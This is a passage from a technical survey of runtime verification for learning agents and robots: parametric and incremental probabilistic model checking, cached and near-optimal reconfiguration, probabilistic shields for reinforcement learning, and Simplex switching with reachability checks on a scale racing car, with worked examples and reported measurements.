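The designers wanted this time to stay below 10 seconds. At p = 0.8, a period of 5.6 seconds gives 9.9 seconds of radio time, which meets the limit. At p = 0.6, the same period gives 24 seconds. Solving the inequality for T shows that the host would have to shorten the period to about 2.5 seconds. According to Filieri and colleagues, a sensor node with the 8 MHz processor can evaluate the formula in less than a millisecond.

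They also compared WM's evaluation times with those of PRISM and another model checker, MRMC, on a server. They used 128 random Markov chains with 50 to 500 states. Four states in each chain had variable transitions, which gave about 40 variables per model. The times for both model checkers rose quickly with the number of states. The time to evaluate a WM formula stayed almost constant and was orders of magnitude lower. The comparison excluded the time PRISM needed to build each model, which favours PRISM, but it also excluded the time WM needed to derive each formula.

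That earlier work can take a lot of time and memory. With one of WM's methods, the amount of computation grows roughly as τᶜ × t³, where t is the number of transient states, c is the number of states with variable transitions and τ is the average number of transitions leaving a state. If each state has five outgoing transitions, every additional state with variable transitions multiplies the computation by about five. Analysing models with only 30 states and 30 variables took up to five and a half minutes and nearly filled the server's 8 gigabytes of memory. WM's other method, which solves a system of equations, handled models with 100 states and up to 45 variables in under five minutes each. PARAM, an earlier tool based on state elimination, always took more than five hours on models with ten variables and over 80 states.

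A five-minute delay before deployment is acceptable. The more serious restriction is that engineers must know in advance which probabilities will vary, and these should be a small fraction of the total. Each formula also applies to only one model structure. The agent can use the message formula for any retry probability, but it needs a new formula if it gains a second radio. An agent that switches between ten structures needs ten formulas for each property, and it can't check a structure that engineers didn't anticipate.

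Some properties produce formulas that are too long to be useful. For a property that refers to another probability, such as "no more than 10 per cent of runs reach a state from which failure is 95 per cent likely", the number of terms can grow as fast as n^(log n) for n states. Long formulas are slow to evaluate, take up memory and can accumulate rounding errors. WM derives its formulas with exact fractions, but the generated code uses floating-point numbers, so two mathematically equal versions of a formula can give slightly different results. A result that exceeds the threshold only in the last few digits is therefore weak evidence.

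The formula's derivatives also show how strongly each variable affects the result. Filieri and colleagues calculate them for a web application that must handle 99.9 per cent of requests successfully. In the conditions they assume, the formula gives only 96.2 per cent. The derivative is −0.97 for the probability that the server is unavailable and −0.45 for the probability of an overload error at the file server. They conclude that the priority is to improve availability, for example by adding web servers.

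Their numbers can also support the opposite choice. The server is unavailable for 1 per cent of requests, so removing that fault would raise the success rate by about 1 percentage point. Removing the file server's 5 per cent error probability would add more than 2 points. Filieri and colleagues warn that a derivative is only an indicator and ignores which changes are feasible. An agent should use it to order the candidates and then evaluate the full formula for each one.

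Engineers can store verdicts instead of a formula. They divide the space of possible parameter values into boxes and verify each box in advance. The agent then looks up the verdict for the box that contains the current values, much as a shield looks up the risk of a single action. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and some boxes near the threshold remain undecided.

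### Reusing earlier results

When a change is small, most of the previous verification may still be valid. Incremental methods find the part of the model that the change affects and verify only that part again. Unlike a precomputed formula, they can handle changes that nobody specified in advance.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply this idea to Markov decision processes in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. One of their test cases is Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices on a network choose their own addresses. A new device picks an address and broadcasts K messages, called probes, to check whether another device is using it. If K increases from 4 to 6, a device that has sent four probes sends a fifth instead of claiming the address. A device that has sent fewer than four behaves as before. The software compares the conditions in the model's description under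 the old and new values of K and re-examines only the states where a condition has changed, along with any new states they lead to.

After building the model, the software solves it by policy iteration. This method starts with one choice of action in every state, computes the resulting probabilities, improves the choices, and repeats until it can't improve them further. Forejt and colleagues start from the best choices in the previous model instead of arbitrary ones. If the models are similar, the old choices are often close to the new optimum, so the calculation needs fewer rounds.

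The gains were uneven. On a benchmark called *mer*, building a series of models took 358 seconds instead of 4,376, which is about twelve times faster. Solving them took 683 seconds instead of 696, so the two phases together were only about five times faster. On the largest Zeroconf models, solving took 4,218 seconds instead of 9,334. In two of the thirteen series, the incremental solver was slightly slower than the ordinary one.

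On large models, these methods are far too slow for a fast control loop. In the large Zeroconf series, K ranges from 10 to 20 and each model has 3 to 6 million states, so the incremental solver needed more than six minutes per model on average. These methods are useful at runtime only if the model is much smaller or the agent can keep its old configuration for several minutes.

Forejt and colleagues handle changes in the model's structure, such as a new value of K, but not changes in its probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu that handles changed probabilities. It divides the model into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another, and solves again only the groups that the change can affect. This reduced verification time by up to two orders of magnitude, but the saving depends on where the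 change occurs. In the message example, Sending and Failed belong to the same group, so the verifier would have to solve the whole model again if p changed. Filieri and colleagues point out that such a method can't guarantee how long a check will take. An agent with a deadline therefore has to plan for the slow case.

Compositional verification addresses the growth in states more directly by checking components separately. Suppose a vehicle's radio meets an assumption, "messages get through", with probability at least 0.98, however the rest of the vehicle behaves. If the navigation system meets its own requirement with probability at least 0.97 whenever that assumption holds, then so does the combined system, and the verifier never has to build the joint model. Gerasimou describes the INVEST framework, which combines this approach with incremental checking and took 10 to 60 per cent as long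 as other compositional methods. However, an expert usually has to find suitable assumptions.

### Caching, looking ahead and settling for less

An agent can also save time without changing the verification algorithm. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks (2014) name three ways to do this in the title of their paper, *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification using Caching, Lookahead, and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*. Gerasimou's thesis explains them in detail and tests them on a simulated underwater vehicle.

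The vehicle measures a property of the ocean, such as salinity, with several sensors. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It must take at least 300 sufficiently accurate measurements per 100 metres and use no more than 400 joules on sensing over that distance. Moving faster leaves less time for measurements and makes each one less likely to be accurate. In one simulated mission, a sensor started measuring more slowly and the vehicle replaced it with another. When the replacement also slowed down, the vehicle continued with a single sensor and reduced its speed.

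Every 5 seconds, the verifier computes the results for the available combinations of sensors and speeds, discards the combinations that violate a requirement, and selects the one that best balances speed and energy. The three techniques shorten this step in different ways.

- Caching stores recent results. If the same combination of sensor rates, sensor settings and speed occurs again, the agent retrieves the answer. When the cache is full, the software discards the entry that has gone unused for longest.
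- Lookahead uses idle processor time to verify situations close to the current one, in case they occur next.
- Near-optimal choice stops the search early. After a learning period of 10 seconds, the agent accepts the first configuration that meets all the requirements and scores at least 90 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest score it has seen. If those scores are 1.5 and 5.5, it accepts anything from 5.1 upwards.

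With three sensors whose rates normally varied by up to 2 per cent, the techniques cut verification operations to 5–8 per cent of the usual number. When the rates varied by up to 10 per cent, cache size mattered much more.

| Technique | 10,000 entries | 100,000 entries | 1,000,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 58.6% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Caching and lookahead | 58.6% | 30.1% | 17.6% |
| Caching and near-optimal choice | 19–23% | 19–23% | 19–23% |

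*Verification operations as a share of those in ordinary runtime quantitative verification, with three sensors and rates varying by up to 10 per cent (Gerasimou).*

The figures for lookahead leave out the operations it performs between steps. Lookahead gives the agent an answer sooner but increases total computation, which is a disadvantage for a vehicle running on batteries. Near-optimal choice reduces both the wait and the total computation, and it still adopts only configurations that meet the requirements. However, the cost of its configurations is higher than that of the best ones, on average by 28 per cent with three sensors and 34 per cent with six.

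The response times are averages over 100 steps, so they understate the delay when the cache has no stored result. If a sensor suddenly fails, the vehicle may enter a situation for which it has no stored results, and it then has to run the full verification when it most needs a quick answer. A precomputed formula takes about the same time in familiar and unfamiliar situations, which makes it easier to fit within a deadline.

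A cache that rounds its inputs can also produce wrong verdicts. In the message example with r = 0.8, a delivery probability of 0.8655 gives a success rate of 0.9699, which narrowly fails. Rounded to two decimals, the input becomes 0.87, and the stored result of 0.9710 passes. Always rounding the delivery probability down would keep the check sound but make it slightly more conservative. The agent can do this only where it knows which rounding direction is safe.

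### Letting a learner propose the candidates

A learning agent can use its experience to check fewer configurations. Suppose it has 10,000 candidates and each takes 50 milliseconds to verify. Checking them all would take more than eight minutes. Checking only the 50 that a learned predictor ranks as most promising would take two and a half seconds.

Letting the predictor choose which configurations to verify is safe as long as the agent adopts only those that pass. The verifier rejects any bad configuration the predictor includes, and the agent loses some performance if the predictor leaves out a good one. If the predictor leaves out every configuration that would have passed, the agent finds no solution even though one exists, so it needs either time for a wider search or a fallback it has already verified.

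In *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*, by Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan, the learner goes further and proposes a single configuration. Their system serves a science fair with about 25,000 visitors in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Battery-powered sensors count people and cars so that displays can direct visitors to venues and car parks with free space. The software can let each sensor make its own decisions, have one central controller decide for all of them, or have several controllers each manage a group. The best arrangement depends on how busy the fair is, and it has to keep energy use below a limit and data traffic within a set range.

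A neural network first forecasts energy use, traffic and the behaviour of each sensor over a coming period, such as the next ten minutes. A reinforcement learner then selects one of the three arrangements. The verifier builds a Markov model from the forecasts and computes how much energy and traffic that arrangement would require. If the result is within the limits, the system adopts the arrangement and the learner receives positive feedback. Otherwise the learner receives negative feedback and has to propose another, so it learns from rejected arrangements without the sensors having to run them.

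Cámara and colleagues report that combining learning with verification led to better decisions than using either alone. Their case shows little about how much verification the combination would save in a large search space, however, because checking all three of its arrangements would take only three verifications. The verdicts also depend on the neural network's forecasts. If the network fails to predict a sudden crowd, the verifier may approve an arrangement suited to a quiet evening.

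Repeated proposals raise the problem that Wan and colleagues identified for action checks. If the verifier calculates the probability exactly, the learner can't get a rejected configuration accepted by proposing it again, because the result will be the same. Some verifiers instead estimate the probability from a sample of simulated runs, and their error bound has to cover all the attempts together. Limiting the number of attempts also helps with timing, since the verifier has to run again after every rejection.

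### How close this is to deployed agents

Most of these measurements come from benchmark models or simulations on powerful computers. Gerasimou simulated the underwater vehicle on a 3.4 GHz desktop processor, and Forejt and colleagues left tests on a deployed adaptive system to future work. The main exception is the radio protocol, whose formula is small enough for a sensor node. Its model has one variable probability and a few states.

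For robots, building the model can be a bigger obstacle than solving it, as it still was in 2026 for Berntzen and colleagues' line-following robot. Before a tool can derive a formula or reuse an old result, an engineer has to decide which states the robot can be in, which events move it between them and which probabilities may change.

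## Blocking unsafe actions with a precomputed table

A robot that issues 20 commands a second has no time to solve a large Markov decision process before each one. Most shields therefore use a table of risks computed from it before deployment. At runtime, the shield looks up the current state and permits only the actions whose risk is below a threshold.

### Computing the risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. Let Vₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation. For every other state, V₀(s) is 0, and the remaining values follow from two equations:

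riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₕ₋₁(s′)

Vₕ(s) = the smallest riskₕ(s, a) among the actions a available in s

The first equation averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The second selects the safest action. The software starts with h = 1 and works upwards, so each round needs only the values from the round before.

In a small example, a robot moves on an icy grid with two rows. The upper row has cells U1 and U2, the lower row has L1 and L2 directly below them, and lava lies south of the lower row. The goal, where the robot is permanently safe, is east of U2 and L2. The robot can head north, east or south. It moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slides one cell south with probability 0.1. If it heads north in the upper row, it hits a wall and stays where it is unless it slides.

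With one step left, the lowest risk is 0 in the upper row and 0.1 in the lower row, where a single slide ends in the lava. With two steps left, it is still 0.1 in the lower row and rises to 0.01 in the upper row, where the robot would have to slide twice to reach the lava. These values give the three-step risks; for example, heading east from L1 has a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

| Cell | North | East | South |
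|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| U2 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| L1 | 0.109 | 0.190 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1 |

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits north and east in the upper row and blocks south. In the lower row, every action exceeds the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback rule. The usual rule permits only the least risky action, which is north from L1 and east from L2.

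The horizon, the number of steps the calculation looks ahead, also matters. With a horizon of one step, heading south from U1 has a risk of 0, so the shield would let the robot into a row where every move is dangerous. But Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that with a very long horizon, the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and that errors in the model accumulate as the horizon grows.

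Jansen and colleagues also use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Their shield permits an action if δ × risk is no greater than the lowest risk available, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, it permits anything up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the shield needs no fallback rule. However, it permits more risk in states where even the safest action is dangerous. With the same δ, it would permit east in L1, at a risk of 0.19, because the safest action there has a risk of 0.109. If a state has a risk-free action, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is 0.

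### Masking the choices or correcting them

The first shields for learning agents did not use probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treated control as a game in which the environment moves and the system replies. Their shield keeps the system out of every state from which the environment could force a violation. To keep interference to a minimum, they required the shield to forbid only actions that could endanger safety.

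They described two places for a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The policy must be able to accept this list, usually as a mask that sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero. A post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. It works with any policy and can sit at the same interception point as the ROS monitors described earlier.

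A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. It can select the least risky action, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest, which disturbs the agent's plan less. A fixed response such as braking is simpler, but engineers have to confirm that it is safe wherever the shield might use it. For example, a robot on the icy grid can still slide when it stays against the wall.

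### Shielding in current practice

Until recently, a researcher who wanted a shield had to extract the table from a command-line tool and write code to connect it to the training software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduced TempestPy, a Python library that does both, in June 2026. The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM modelling language, a property such as "do not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. The library computes the table once, before training, then wraps the agent's environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield.

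The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If the function places the robot one cell too far north on the icy grid, the shield will read the upper row's risks while the robot is next to the lava.

The library's developers tested it on a larger slippery grid, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and five training runs for each setting. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling in throughout training. In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The software modeled the opponent as always making the worst possible move for the agent, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded one was still being caught at a steady rate when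 training ended.

The software generates the PRISM model for these grids automatically from the environment's source code, so the two are guaranteed to match. This method would not work for a robot in a real building, because a building has no source code to translate. The developers list automatic models for a robotics simulator as future work. They also note that the tool still stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces.

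### How large the table becomes

A table that stores only verdicts needs one bit for each combination of state and action. One million states with five actions each take 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. That is modest for a robot's main computer, but about 13 times the flash memory of the sensor node that Filieri and colleagues considered. Storing each risk as a 4-byte number raises the total to 20 megabytes, but lets the shield change its threshold during operation without a new calculation.

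The total grows quickly when the state includes several continuous quantities. Suppose a robot has to avoid a person, and the state consists of the robot's two coordinates, heading and speed, and the person's two coordinates. Dividing each of these six quantities into 50 cells gives 50⁶, or 15.6 billion, states. With five actions, the verdicts alone take 9.8 gigabytes and the 4-byte risks take 313 gigabytes. Halving the width of every cell multiplies both figures by 64. Wider cells save memory, but each one covers more varied real situations, and its entry has to be right for the worst of them.

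Leaving out whatever does not affect safety reduces the table much more. Jansen and colleagues built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots remain. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, and without them the model has about 10¹² states. The researchers also ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player within the 10-step horizon, and analysed each decision separately on a model of about a million states. The largest shield, for a maze with four ghosts, still required 269,426 runs of the model checker and took five and a half hours on one processor core.

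One of their shortcuts can make the shield unsound. They computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the events were independent. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. The player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate risks may be close to zero even though the player can't escape both ghosts together.

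A short horizon also limits what the shield can prevent. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games the agent won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it raised the share only from 1 to 7 per cent, and in the largest maze the agent won no games with or without it. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ahead ten steps does not prevent three or four ghosts from gradually surrounding the player.

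Another way to save work is to shield only the critical places. In a simulated warehouse, the same researchers shielded the crossings nearest the exit, where all the forklifts had to deliver their packages. Shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more made little further difference.

### Computing risks only for the next decision

Most entries in a large table describe situations that the agent will never meet. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the shield during operation, only for the states just ahead. This method suits an agent that decides only occasionally. For example, a service robot travelling down a 10-metre corridor at half a metre per second has nothing to decide until it reaches the junction at the end, so the software has 20 seconds to compute the shield for that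 junction.

The calculation starts as soon as the robot enters the corridor. Other robots will move before it arrives, so the software calculates where they could be by then and how likely each position is. From each of these positions, it extends the model over a fixed number of steps. It then computes the lowest probability of a collision for each corridor the robot could take next, and the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

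The first result averages the risk over all the positions the other robots might reach. If another robot has a 5 per cent chance of turning into a narrow corridor, the average risk of entering it may be about 0.05. Once that robot has turned in, the risk is close to 1. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recompute the shield whenever another robot makes a decision, if enough time remains. They can reuse most of the earlier values, and a corridor that had no risk still has none, because it was safe whatever the other robots did.

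The method does not guarantee a maximum computation time, so the robot may reach the junction before the answer is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can safely wait. They also advise a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, so that the shield considers what happens at the far end of a corridor before approving it. The method cannot be used for a controller that chooses a new velocity every 50 milliseconds, because if every state required a decision, there would be almost no time to compute and the model would grow too large.

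### Small permitted risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If an agent takes an independent 2 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent.

The same thing can happen on the icy grid. Suppose an untrained agent in U1 keeps heading north into the wall. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits this every time, because the three-step risk is 0.019. When the agent slides down to L1, the fallback rule permits north, which usually takes it back to U1. Over 100 steps, the agent ends up in the lava with probability 0.60, even though the shield permitted every action. The recursion assumes that the agent will make the safest choices later, but the shield doesn't force it to.

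An engineer could divide the acceptable risk equally among the steps. If a run of 100 steps is allowed to fail with probability 0.2, each action could add at most 0.002. This is sound but very conservative, because it would forbid an action with a risk of 0.1 even if the agent took no other risk during the run.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the verdict depend on the history of the run. In one of its examples, the agent meets three hazards in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure. It can avoid the first two but not the third. Suppose the limit for the run is 20 per cent. Accepting one of the optional risks is allowed, because the total, including the unavoidable risk, is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Accepting both would raise the total to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. Whether the second risk is acceptable therefore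 depends on what the agent did at the first, and a table indexed only by the current state cannot record that.

The shield can enforce a limit on total risk by keeping a running tally. For each choice, it subtracts the lowest risk available from the risk of the chosen action, multiplies the difference by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to the tally. The tally can't exceed 0.10, which is the limit of 0.20 minus the unavoidable risk of 0.10. The first optional risk adds 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, so the shield permits it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the tally to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

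The tally is still incomplete because it covers only the path the agent took. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of failure is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield can't distinguish these policies by observing the agent in one room, because that doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other. A shield that permits the fatal action in both rooms is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that met the limit.

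Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. The theorem applies to shields that base their decisions only on the run so far and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the safe policies, so they must assume a different set-up. For example, an agent could commit before the coin toss to how much risk it would take in each room.

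Their practical solution gives up some permissiveness. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and keeps a list of exceptions, each consisting of a history and a risky action that the agent may take after it. Before adding an exception, the software computes the worst result any agent could produce with the new exception and those already on the list, and rejects the new one if that result exceeds the limit. In the coin example, the software allows the fatal action in whichever room it considers first and keeps the one in the other room blocked.

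The software can build the list in advance from logs of the agent's behaviour or extend it during operation. If it extends the list during operation, it must wait until a run has ended before adding anything. Otherwise it could permit the fatal action in whichever room the toss sends the agent to, and the agent would fail every time.

### Measurements of safety, permissiveness and speed

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on simulated tasks, including two drone-delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. The results below are for an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a 20 per cent limit on failures.

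| Shield | Small task: failures | Small task: actions allowed | Small task: queries per second | Large task: failures | Large task: actions allowed | Large task: queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | – | 91.2% | 100% | – |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 2,700 | 0% | 16.0% | 2,200 |
| Per-step threshold | 24.0% | 100% | 2,600 | 13.9% | 91.5% | 2,200 |
| Running tally | 24.2% | 100% | 1,800 | 58.6% | 96.7% | 1,500 |
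| List built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 1,600 | 20.0% | 74.3% | 1,800 |
| List built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% | 700 | 19.7% | 73.3% | 900 |

*The failure rates for the running tally and for the list built during operation are estimates from simulations (Heck and colleagues).*

The per-step threshold had no effect on the small task. On the large one, it kept failures below the limit and allowed more actions than either list. The method doesn't guarantee this result, and an engineer would have to analyse each agent separately to find out whether it held. The running tally allowed far too many failures on the large task, as the coin example suggests. Only the lists and the shield that allowed only the safest actions came with a guarantee, and the lists let the agent make three to five times as many of its own choices as that shield did.

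The query rates include the time needed to simulate the task. On the small task, a step with the list built during operation took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the shield that allowed only the safest actions. Both would fit within the 10 milliseconds left for checking in the earlier example, but these are averages from one core of a server processor. The list is also slower to use in longer runs. With 200 steps per run instead of 50, the rate on the small task fell from 700 queries a second to 300. The list built during operation also used more memory, 432 megabytes compared with about 2 for the simple shields.

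How well a list works also depends on the agent. An agent that acted at random on the small task rarely repeated a history, so the list built from logs allowed it no more than the shield that permitted only the safest actions. A version of the list that used only the state, without the history, allowed 81 per cent of the random agent's choices instead of 72 per cent, with 2.7 per cent failures. The same version allowed only 24 per cent of the reward-seeking agent's choices, far fewer than the full list did.

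If an agent keeps learning, updates to its policy do not affect the guarantee. But the exceptions on the list come from the agent's earlier behaviour, and they use up the permitted risk even if the new policy never needs them. Heck and colleagues warn that less useful choices added early can keep out better ones later. To make room for the new policy's choices, an engineer may have to discard the list and start again with only the safest actions.

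## Predicting where an action leads and switching to a backup controller

A table of risks can need billions of entries for a robot that moves through continuous space. A monitor can instead use the robot's equations of motion to calculate where a proposed command would take the robot, given the current position, heading and speed.

A robot can be moving too fast to stop in time even though it has not yet broken any rule. Monitors for physical agents therefore usually come with a backup controller, and they check whether that controller could still bring the robot to safety after the proposed command.

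### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module chooses between a learned controller and a backup controller in every control period. The learned controller may act only while the backup could still recover. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a car with dual controls, where a student may drive as long as the instructor could still prevent an accident. Published descriptions of the architecture go back to at least 2001, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still uses it as the runtime layer around learned controllers.

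Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1.8 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.8² / 2, or 1.62 metres, to stop. The robot is 1.75 metres from the wall when the learned controller proposes to keep going at the same speed. After one 50-millisecond period it would be 1.66 metres away, which still leaves room to brake, so the decision module passes the command. In the next period the learned controller proposes the same thing. That would leave only 1.57 metres, so the module switches to the backup while the robot is still 1.66 metres away, and the robot stops 4 centimetres from the wall.

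The decision module tests the state the command would lead to. If it tested only the current state, it would pass the second command too, and the robot would hit the wall.

A monitor that switches too early can also fail to protect people, because they may turn it off. The developers of the F-16 collision-avoidance system encountered this problem. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system computes where its recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they felt one was needed. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off.

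The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. If it returned control as soon as the check passed, the robot might switch between controllers many times a second, which wears out the motors and can make the motion unstable. In Musau and colleagues' system, the module waits until the learned controller's proposals have been safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. The F-16 system continues its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

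The braking robot has a simple formula for recovery, but most robots do not. Engineers can compute in advance the region of states from which the backup can recover and have the decision module check whether the predicted state is inside it, or they can have the module simulate the backup during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that regions become very hard to compute for complex systems, while simulating one recovery usually remains manageable. But a simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Engineers can also combine the two methods by proving a small region safe in advance and having the module check by simulation that the backup brings the robot into it.

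### Computing a reachable set in the control loop

If the robot's speed and heading are known only approximately, the monitor has to account for every state the robot could be in within a given time, not just one simulated path. These states make up the reachable set. The exact set can rarely be computed for realistic motion, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it.

Musau and colleagues use boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The software divides the next second into short steps. For each step, it finds the slowest and fastest rate at which each quantity could change, and extends the box accordingly. It then tests whether any box overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the track. It also computes boxes for other cars, assuming they keep their current speed and direction.

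The length of the steps determines how much larger the boxes are than the region the system can actually reach. Suppose a car travels at 1 metre per second and turns left at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. After one second it has moved 0.46 metres to the left. If the software treats that second as a single step, it uses only the range of the car's sideways speed, 0 to 0.84 metres per second, so its box extends 0.84 metres to the left. A wall 0.6 metres to the left would overlap the box, although the car would not reach it in that second.

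To remove such false alarms, the software keeps halving the step and starting again while time remains. Each pass has twice as many boxes as the one before, so it takes about twice as long. The table shows this for the turning car if the first pass takes 1 millisecond and the check may use 25 milliseconds.

| Pass | Steps | Computed movement to the left | Overlaps the wall? | Time for pass | Total time |
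|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.84 m | Yes | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 to 0.66 m | Yes | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 0.35 to 0.56 m | No | 4 ms | 7 ms |
| 4 | 8 | 0.41 to 0.51 m | No | 8 ms | 15 ms |

A fifth pass would take 16 milliseconds and only 10 remain, so the software stops and returns the result of the fourth. The third pass had already proved that the car would miss the wall, because the boxes contain every position the model allows and none of them overlapped the wall. An overlap would not have proved that the car would hit the wall, since it may disappear with shorter steps.

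This design suits a control loop because it produces a result early and more time only improves it. The software must finish a pass before using its result, because a half-finished set could miss an obstacle. It therefore predicts how long the next pass will take, adds a margin, and starts the pass only if it should finish in the time left.

### The F1/10 experiments

Musau and colleagues tested this check on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The controllers issued 20 commands a second, so the 25 milliseconds allowed for the check was half of each control period. The software predicted the car's motion 1 second ahead because the car could stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

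On the real car, the check ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. The researchers made 30 one-minute runs for each combination of speed and time allowance.

| Car speed | Time allowed | Average check | Longest check in a run (average over runs) | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
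| 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

*Timings on the Jetson TX2, from Musau and colleagues.*

At 1 metre per second, the check missed a deadline about every 3 seconds with the 10-millisecond allowance. With 25 milliseconds, it missed about 11 deadlines in the half-hour of driving. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will get the processor. The researchers also chose to fit in as many passes as possible, at the risk of an occasional overrun. The worst case could be longer than the longest times they measured.

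The Jetson results may also understate the time a check needs. In simulation, a laptop with a faster processor was slower, averaging about 15 milliseconds and missing 2.6 to 2.8 per cent of its 25-millisecond deadlines. Musau and colleagues attribute the difference to the real track, which was so narrow that most checks found an overlap. The software abandons a pass at the first overlap but must compute every box to prove that the way is clear. The Jetson would probably have needed longer on an open track.

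These timings date from 2022, and a newer board should complete more passes. The collision results depend less on the hardware. In simulated races, the researchers compared a controller that followed a fixed path, a neural network trained to imitate it from camera images, and a controller that steered toward the widest gap. They varied the speed, the number of cars and the presence of obstacles, and ran each of the twelve combinations five times.

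| Controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

*Totals calculated from the collision rates that Musau and colleagues report.*

Musau and colleagues' figures show that the gap follower collided more often with Simplex, although they write that collisions fell for all three controllers. With Simplex, it collided ten times, all at 0.5 metres per second in the races with fewer cars, where it had not collided without Simplex. The backup was a version of the same gap follower limited to 0.3 metres per second, and it stopped whenever an obstacle came within half a metre. Switching to it may have left the car in the way of its faster opponents.

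The software checked only whether the car would avoid a collision if it held the learned controller's command for a second. It did not check whether this backup could recover, and nobody had proved the backup safe. A car that can drive on for a second usually has room to stop, but another car may swerve into its path and make a collision unavoidable. Checking further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the software used the backup much more.

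Uncertainty in the model also reduces how often the neural network keeps control. The researchers replaced the fixed values in the car's equations with intervals. The network drove about 80 per cent of the time with no uncertainty, 56 per cent with 25 per cent uncertainty, and 38 per cent with 45 per cent uncertainty. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network drove less than 2 per cent of the time at the highest level of uncertainty, because the boxes had become so large that they nearly always overlapped something.

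### Checking the backup's plan instead of proving the backup

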